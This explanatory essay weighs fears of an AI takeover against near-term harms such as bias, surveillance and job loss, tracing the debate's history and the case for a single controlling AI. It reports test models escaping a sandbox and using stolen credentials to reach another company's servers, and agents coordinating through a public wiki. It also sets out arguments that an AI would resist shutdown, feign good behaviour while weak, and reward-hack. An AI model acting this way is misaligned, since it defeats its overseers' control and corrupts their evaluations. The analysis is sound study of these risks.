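# Fear of a single controlling AI and the near-term harms of AI: why their relative weight is contested

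## What are the two fears being compared?

Some people fear that an artificial intelligence (AI), or many copies of one acting together, will take control of human affairs and keep it. Others say people should worry instead about harms that are already happening or expected soon: job losses, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few firms and governments.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a large group of cooperating AI programs might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and called on the industry to slow down. Later that month, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the likelier danger is people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Neither writer sees only one danger. Amodei lists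 loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and Franzen sees great value in international work on AI security. They disagree about how much weight each danger deserves, but the extent of their disagreement is hard to tell at first because several of the key words have more than one meaning.

### Models, agents and the single controller

An AI model is a program that nobody writes line by line. Developers set up a very large network of simple calculations, then train it by adjusting the numbers in it, often many billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight"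 and means the developer can no longer switch off every copy.

An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei describes a very capable future agent that works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would, and comes back only for clarification. That independence is useful, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it gives people less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does damage.

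Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. By this definition, a dictatorship that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

The first fear, called the single-controller fear here, is that one AI system, or many copies acting as one, will gain lasting control over human affairs. It is narrower than what researchers call "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that phrase for any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Several unrelated systems could be out of control in that sense without any of them gaining control over human affairs.

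The popular image of a machine ruler comes largely from fiction. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network named Skynet turns on the people who built it, and in *Star Trek*, the Borg are part-machine beings who share knowledge through a linked mind. People use the phrase "hive mind" for both, though Skynet is a single system rather than many linked beings.

### What "hive mind" can mean

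The simplest meaning is a single system: one AI that runs in one place, or across many machines, and makes all the decisions itself.

A different meaning is many copies of one model, an idea with a real technical basis. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, compared two ways of holding knowledge. A brain's knowledge depends on the quirks of that particular brain, so it dies with its owner and can be passed on only by a younger brain imitating an older one, which is slow. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data, and each ends up with slightly different weights. Because the weights are arranged the same way in every copy, a developer can average them number by number, giving every copy some of what all the others learned.

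Hinton describes shared learning, which does not by itself give the copies a shared aim. A company may run a million copies of a model for a million customers, each copy following different instructions. Copies also don't automatically keep learning from one another after release. Announcing a 2024 paper on the subject in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Loughborough University noted that large models such as ChatGPT acquired most of their knowledge in training and could not continue learning afterwards. People dispute whether copies with the same weights would still end up pursuing one goal together, which is part of the argument for expecting a takeover.

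The third meaning is many agents, possibly built on different models, that cooperate on a task. This is usually called a "swarm", and it is what Amodei warned about. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes two incidents as background. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a "sandbox", a closed test environment, and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated as separate workers would, rather than as a single mind, by leaving messages for one another on a public wiki. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the reporter that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it. That seems a fair correction to talk of machines with a secret agenda, but it is less reassuring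 about future behavior, since such training still leads agents to coordinate.

Sharing knowledge can also be a reason for optimism. A 2024 paper from Loughborough University and its partners compares what it calls "Collective AI", a network of AI units that pass skills to each other, to the Borg. Its lead researcher, Andrea Soltoggio, still expects the network to make domination less likely, because each unit would keep its own objectives, giving "a democracy of AI agents" instead of a few large systems. The Borg can therefore illustrate either a single will or many separate ones, depending on whether the units share goals as well as knowledge.

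The phrase also has a use unrelated to control. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions and found that they tend to give similar answers. Most of them, for example, compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. For 100 of the questions, the researchers collected 50 responses from each model and scored how alike they were. Texts with nearly the same content score close to 1 on the scale they used, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82.

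*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this overstates the case, mainly because the scoring software rates two answers to the same question as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some sameness remains after correcting for this. The dispute is about creativity and variety. Writing alike doesn't mean that models are in contact with each other, so this research isn't evidence for or against a takeover.

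### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a useful term, "singleton", for the end state that people fear. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

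Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as well as a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

A singleton is not bad by definition. Bostrom was interested in the idea because a single top-level agency could solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races. The danger is that a bad singleton, with good enough surveillance, might last indefinitely. When one country adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, its neighbours can outcompete or invade it, and better-run societies remain as an example. A singleton has no neighbours to provide these checks. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would eventually form a singleton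 of some kind.

The single-controller fear is about one kind of singleton, a bad one run by an AI. Much of what makes it frightening, above all its irreversibility, would apply equally to a bad singleton run by a person.

### Near-term harms

The other fear is of what researchers call near-term harms, which AI is already causing or which people expect it to cause within a few years. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes the usual examples as concrete and fairly well understood. Its examples include data privacy, biased algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. Three kinds of near-term harm matter most for the comparison with takeover.

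One near-term harm is labour disruption, where AI does work that people used to be paid for, leading to lost jobs, lower wages or fewer openings for beginners. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Another near-term harm is surveillance. Cameras and databases have existed for decades, but people had to watch the footage and read the files. AI can do both at a scale that no police force or employer could staff, and it can attach a name or a risk score to what it finds.

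The last is concentration of power, in which a few people, firms or states come to hold economic, political or military control. Some critics think the fear of a single controlling AI itself contributes to this. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology leaders who present a god-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it.

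### Three questions that people run together

"Takeover or present harms?" sounds like one choice. It contains at least three questions, and a person can answer them independently.

The controller may be a machine, or it may be people who own or command machines. Gradual disempowerment is an in-between possibility, in which AI takes over roles in the economy, culture and government bit by bit, and humans lose influence without any person or machine seizing control.

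Prunkl and Whittlestone show that writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for several things at once: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A problem can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. An unfair algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench inequality for generations. And if Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is anywhere near right, an uncontrolled AI swarm is a near-term problem in timing, although hardly anyone calls it one.

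*How good is the evidence?* Some harms are measured, meaning that someone has documented or counted actual cases. Others are inferred from partial data or from smaller events of the same kind. Others are speculative and rest mainly on argument about systems or situations that do not exist yet. One story can involve all three. The break-in at Hugging Face is documented. The claim that more capable agents could do far worse is an inference. The claim that such agents would go on to govern the world is speculative, though it could still be true.

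Four cases give quite different sets of answers:

| Case | Who holds control? | When? | How good is the evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police arrest the wrong person because face-recognition software matched a photograph to them | People, relying on a machine | Now | Measured: there are documented cases |
| Mass unemployment | People, mainly employers and the owners of AI | Later, with possible early signs now | Inferred from data on particular jobs and age groups |
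| A coup by people using AI | A small group of people | The concentration of power is a present trend; the coup would come later | Partly measured for the trend, speculative for the coup |
| A takeover by AI | A machine, or many copies acting as one | Disputed: within years, much later, or never | Speculative, with some inference from tests and incidents |

The coup belongs on both sides of the usual contrast. As with other near-term harms, people hold the control and the trend that might lead to it has already begun, but it could be permanent, like a takeover by AI. Two decades ago, Bostrom described how a state, an elite group or one individual could gain a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and use it against everybody else. Later writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate all rivals. People who worry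 about human tyranny and people who worry about machine tyranny may be worrying about the same lead, and differ only over whether humans or an AI would end up with it.

Critics of the single-controller fear also object to it for different reasons. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. His objection is about timing, so fast progress weakens it. Franzen's objection doesn't depend on slow progress. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs to fight back with, so the concern should be what people do with AI. Rebutting this would require showing that an AI can be intelligent without having good values, or that the friendly AIs would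 lose. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, disputes the evidence. He told ABC News that the Hugging Face break-in was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. A person could accept that reading of the incident and still expect a takeover within a few years on other grounds.

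## How did takeover and present-day harm become rival concerns?

Some of the first people to worry about machines taking control also worried about what machines would do to workers. The two concerns became rivals much later, as each gained its own researchers, funders and open letters.

### One worry among several

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans, as ABC News recalled in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, explained more fully how this might happen in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already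 beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that such a machine could act so fast that people would understand what it was doing too late to intervene.

ABC News summarises Wiener's warning as one about machines pursuing their own objectives, but his examples are mostly of machines that do exactly what people told them to. The danger can come from a badly specified purpose that people have no time to correct. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules of the game left out what the country wanted.

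Wiener had been at least as worried about jobs. In a 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, he predicted factories without employees and "disastrous" unemployment within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war sped things up. He had just refused to advise a large company on building such machinery, but he expected someone else to do it. So he offered to support the union whether it tried to suppress the technology or to share in producing it and keep the profits for workers. Time magazine noted that people had dismissed his unemployment warnings as alarmist, a charge that critics now more often make against people who fear takeover.

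Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the fear of takeover at length in academic terms and brought it to a much larger audience. By then the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were also saying publicly that AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers together in Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, wanted to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought the press was giving their field a bad name.

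The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter calling for research to make AI beneficial and ensure that it does what people want. More than 70 scientists had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total later passed 8,000. The signatories included Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought the alarm was exaggerated.

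The letter came with a detailed research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) republished under the same title. Its short-term half covers unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons, and the possibility that the harms of automation will fall unequally by race, class and gender. The long-term half is about keeping control of machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified this half as a kind of insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a modest research budget is likewise justified if the chance of disaster is not negligible, which doesn't require anyone to care less about jobs or privacy.

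### From "too early" to "a distraction"

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it premature to worry about the long-term risks. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared this to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and guessed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever. He said the effect on jobs was the bigger worry. One of his arguments was that translation software had been trained on far more text than any human could read and still translated far worse than people did. This was a fair point about the systems of 2015 but is a poor guide to current ones.

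At first Ng was tolerant of people who disagreed. Fortune (2016) reported Ng saying that he didn't object to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. A year later he was more critical, telling an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of job displacement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). This is an early form of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to AI takeover draws attention and resources away from near-term harms. The Mars comparison implied only that people who worried about takeover too early were wasting their own time, whereas the distraction argument implies that they are hurting others. Whether or not the claim is true, the two concerns were in competition once people believed it.

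### The growth of AI ethics research

Meanwhile, other researchers were measuring what AI already did to people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, studied commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. They first used a dermatologists' skin-type scale to sort the faces in two photograph collections that developers used to test such software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other, so a product could do very well on either while often failing on darker faces. They then built a collection balanced by sex and skin type and tested three commercial products on it. The products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin and very few on men with lighter skin.

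An overall accuracy score would have hidden this gap. The study also gave critics of the industry a harm that anyone could count, in products already on sale, from companies that could fix it. People worried about takeover had no such example. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, credit well-publicised cases of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with driving changes in AI policy. They mention the opposition to an algorithm Britain used in selecting visa applicants, and an American law on AI in video job interviews.

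Gebru went on to co-lead a team on ethical AI at Google. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the large language models that now power chatbots. The title refers to a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that such models absorb prejudice from the internet text they train on, that the datasets had become too big for anyone to document properly, and that training consumed a great deal of energy. Google told the co-authors it employed to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out three months later, and Gebru founded an independent laboratory, the Distributed AI Research Institute.

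Gebru's departure from Google made the dispute partly about trust. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), a survey of the quarrel, describes ethics researchers' complaint that companies punished people for raising present harms, and that many of the same companies now spend heavily on the takeover problem, or at least claim to care about it. Someone who had watched Gebru leave might well think that a technology executive warning about superintelligence was changing the subject.

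### The public letters of 2023

The dispute reached a wide audience in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published another open letter, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The 2015 signatories had asked for research, which placed no burden on the industry, whereas these signatories asked companies to halt some of their work. Like the 2015 letter, the new one mixed the two concerns, with questions about propaganda and lost jobs next to one about losing control of civilisation, and it cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support.

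Within days, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on the paper published a critical reply to the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-made material, but said that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power, and said the companies building the systems were responsible. Instead of a pause, they asked for regulation that would require companies to disclose when people are dealing with machine-made content, document their training data and be accountable for what their products do.

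In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. It also did not mention bias, surveillance or jobs, so people worried about those things had no reason to sign it, whereas the letters of 2015 and March 2023 had given them one.

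The editors of *Nature* answered in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that extinction talk encouraged countries to race for the technology and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. They called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. Ng had been making the same distraction argument at business events six years earlier.

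### Two research communities

By this time the AI safety and AI ethics communities differed in much more than their forecasts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others, presented such concerns as engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, along with research on biased algorithms. It also acquired its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and *Gender Shades* appeared at the first one.

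The money came from different places too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the 2015 conference (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for research to put it into effect, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, later brought the safety community more supporters. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that this community is better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in government. Some safety researchers deny any such imbalance.

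The two sides have different ideas of what counts as evidence. Ethics researchers can point to measured harms, as in *Gender Shades*, while safety researchers have to reason from theory and from small failures in existing systems. Stix and Maas ask whether such failures are small-scale versions of what a far more capable AI would do, or whether that reading goes beyond the evidence. Careful people can disagree about this even when they look at the same reward-hacking experiment. Ethics researchers also doubt tests that examine a model by itself. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that these tests miss how values arise between a model, its users and the institutions around it.

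According to Bristow and colleagues, one root disagreement is whether AI agents beyond all human control are likely. The safety community generally thinks such agents will eventually be possible, while the ethics community considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This affects how urgent each side thinks the problem is, which regulations it considers proportionate, and even whether it believes someone who raises the problem is acting in good faith. If they agreed on the forecast, they would still disagree about whose interests to prioritize and who is responsible. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Ethics researchers hold developers accountable for what they build, whereas safety researchers often see developers as caught in a race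 that no single company can leave.

Bristow and colleagues warn that these are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. Both communities doubt that technology companies can be trusted to regulate themselves, and they support many of the same laws.

### The TESCREAL critique

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a sweeping attack on the safety community's origins. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these overlapping movements seek to improve or transcend the human body through technology, while longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements provide much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a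 human's, and that their ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in these movements, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people.

Bristow and colleagues report two replies. The first is that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas. A person can give to effective charities without wanting to transcend the human body. The second is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The second reply seems right about the risk itself. If an argument that AI could take over is bad, critics should be able to find the faulty step without researching who first made it, and Wiener reached his version decades before most of these movements existed. The history is more relevant to deciding whose advice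 governments should trust and whose interests a small, fairly uniform group is likely to overlook.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. They say engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it is supposed to do, but nobody can adequately test a system meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build narrower tools. A safety researcher could accept this argument almost unchanged as a reason to fear AGI, although Gebru and Torres doubt that companies can build it.

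### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split in December 2025. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety (44.6%), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (45.9%), and those with both as mixed (9.5%). They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that person's papers combined, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

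The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, but there are reasons to treat this number with caution. The study classifies 51% of the authors on its map as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a field split into two closed camps. Some of the clustering also comes from the method. The study labels authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically share part of the evidence for their labels. Any two research topics would look somewhat separate on this test, and the study doesn't compare these two with another pair.

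The researchers also looked at how chains of co-authors connect authors in one community to authors in the other. They then shuffled the labels at random and measured again to see how much of the pattern came from the network's general shape.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest chains between the communities that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
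| The same, for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude from the first two rows that contact between the communities depends on a handful of people. This is true, but the shuffled figures are nearly as high, so most of the dependence comes from how co-authorship works in AI research, where a few prolific people connect everyone. The last row is better evidence of a divide. Safety and ethics authors are about a fifth less likely to be within five steps of each other than chance would predict, which is a real separation but a much milder one than 83.1% suggests. Co-authorship data also can't show whether people read each other's work.

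### Attempts at reconciliation

Efforts to end the quarrel began well before 2023. The researcher Seth Baum had named the sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called the divide a mistake and argued that the connections between the two sets of concerns deserved more attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone write that these proposals arose from growing hostility, in which one camp called the other's concerns overblown and some in the second camp replied that their concerns dwarfed all others.

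Stix and Maas made a more practical suggestion, because it didn't require anyone to change their mind. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a policy while leaving their reasons for it unresolved. This suits cases where the disagreement won't end soon and the practical problem can't wait. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible.

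Stix and Maas also drew on the history of other technologies. A public feud among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s reduced the field to a caricature and, Stix and Maas argued, deprived it of a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few agreed goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided AI community as a set of competing interest groups.

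The 2023 pause letter showed how hard it is to reach an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policies without having to agree on the reasons. Gebru and her co-authors already agreed with some of the letter's proposals but objected to the reasons it gave for them. A more careful attempt came that October, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, jointly called for three American policies to address both current and future harms.

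In October 2025 the institute tried again with a very short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The preamble mentions people becoming economically obsolete and losing their civil liberties as well as extinction, so people could sign out of fear of any of these without deciding which was the greatest risk.

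## Why do some expect one AI, or many copies acting as one, to take control?

The 2023 statement on extinction gave no reasons, but two books supply most of them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, worked out how a single AI might come to rule the world. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument the books share has roughly five steps:

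1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up, and each better model speeds it up further.
2. One developer pulls ahead, because whoever gets this process going first improves fastest.
3. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The system behind the lead has goals that differ from ours, because training doesn't give developers exact control over a system's goals.
5. The system resists correction, because people who switched it off or retrained it would stop it from reaching those goals.

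Bostrom writes at length about the first three steps. Yudkowsky and Soares focus most on the last two and think it hardly matters which company or country gets there first. Neither book assumes that the AI is conscious or hates anybody, just as a chess program needs no ill will to take an opponent's queen.

For step 4, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because sweetness was a sign of energy. Their descendants still seek sweetness without the energy, and have invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to produce outputs that people approve of might likewise end up pursuing something that merely accompanied approval during training.

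Step 5 rests on the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton, shortly after leaving Google in 2023, expected an AI that can set its own subgoals to work out quickly that more control helps with everything else. Bostrom adds that such a system would have reason to behave well while it was still weak enough for people to correct it. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety. This also makes the argument hard to refute by observation, which is one reason sceptics distrust it.

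### Where critics think the argument is weakest

Critics dispute different steps. Franzen's view that a highly intelligent AI would value humanity is an objection to step 4. The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to step 5, arguing that machines will have no urge to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. Defenders answer that nobody needs to program it in, because an agent can't finish its task if it has been switched off.

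The economist Robin Hanson thinks the weakest point is the idea that one system could improve faster than everyone else, which turns the lead of step 2 into the decisive advantage of step 3. He argues that an AI would have to be far better at improving software than the rest of the world combined to do this. New technology normally comes from many people making small advances in many places, and rivals copy what works.

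Bostrom's answer depends on how fast AI improves. If it took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, competitors would have time to catch up, but if it took days or weeks, the leader might finish before the next project had properly started. Even a moderate speed-up makes a given lead matter more. If a field starts moving twice as fast, a company six months ahead is ahead by what used to be a year's progress.

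A lead in software is still far from a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to take over the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom thinks human governments hold back in such situations because they are unsure they would win, have to keep their own side together and have moral scruples, and that an AI might have none of these restraints. That is a reason to think an AI might use such an advantage, but not that it could get one. Factories, laboratories and armies are limited by how fast physical work can be done, and even Amodei, who expects future models to absorb information and act 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, accepts that the outside world may slow them down. Rival AI systems might also hold a leader back.

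The five steps aren't independent, so we can't multiply their separate chances to get the chance that all five are true. That calculation would give about 8% if each step had a 60% chance. Very fast progress at step 1 would make steps 2 and 3 more likely and leave less time to fix step 4. Step 1 therefore deserves the closest look, and it also has the best evidence.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

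In Bostrom's formula for the first step, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If AI supplies more and more of the effort, the total effort grows. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the difficulty grows too.

The best current evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI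 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with other reasonable analyses of the same scores giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't settle the matter themselves. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers speed up.

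Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to account for the whole increase. Suppose computing power and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If computing power used to contribute only half as much as methods, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

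Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour by itself brings diminishing returns. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. In a standard economic model, progress in methods then rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra roughly estimates that it would take about ten times the labour today, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If better models speed up the researchers even more, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

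Cotra's figures also allow a less dramatic reading, since a tenfold boost to researchers has only doubled the pace of progress. To keep accelerating progress, AI has to keep multiplying researchers' output faster than new ideas get harder to find, with limited computing power for experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told it of early signs that this might change soon. Step 1 has therefore begun at one company at least, but nobody has shown that it will lead to runaway acceleration.

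### How digital minds learn together

Geoffrey Hinton's reason for expecting AI to overtake people concerns how digital systems learn, and it is the best technical basis for talk of a hive mind. Suppose a developer has N copies of a model, all starting with the same weights. They can learn together as follows:

1. Each copy gets a different batch of data. One might read medical papers while another reads computer code.
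2. Each copy works out how its own weights should change to do better on its own batch.
3. The developer's software adds up the N proposed changes to each weight and divides by N.
4. Every copy applies this average change, so all the copies are identical again, and the process starts over with new data.

For example, a weight might be 0.50 in three copies. Training on separate data would raise it by 0.03 in the first copy, lower it by 0.01 in the second, and raise it by 0.01 in the third. The average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in all three. Every other weight is updated the same way, so each copy is also adjusted for data that only the others trained on.

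In his lectures, Hinton compares speech with the way copies of a model share what they learn. A spoken sentence carries a few hundred bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can pass on 16 trillion bits in one exchange, tens of billions of times as much. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

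The comparison measures how much the copies can send, not how much they learn. Most of those trillions of bits describe tiny adjustments, many of them close to noise, while a short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can matter a great deal to the person who hears it. The picture of many minds pooling their experience is also somewhat misleading. When the copies average their adjustments after every small batch, the result is the same as if one model had studied all the batches together, so it is probably more accurate to picture one student reading thousands of books at once.

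A more important limit is that all this happens during training. Hinton said in 2023 that whenever one model learns something, all the others know it. But released copies normally have fixed weights, so a copy that helps someone in Toronto with a tax return learns nothing that a copy in Paris can use, unless somebody passes it on. Agents working together share what they find through messages and stored notes. They can do this much faster than people can, but they are still communicating in sentences, the narrow channel that Hinton contrasted with weight averaging.

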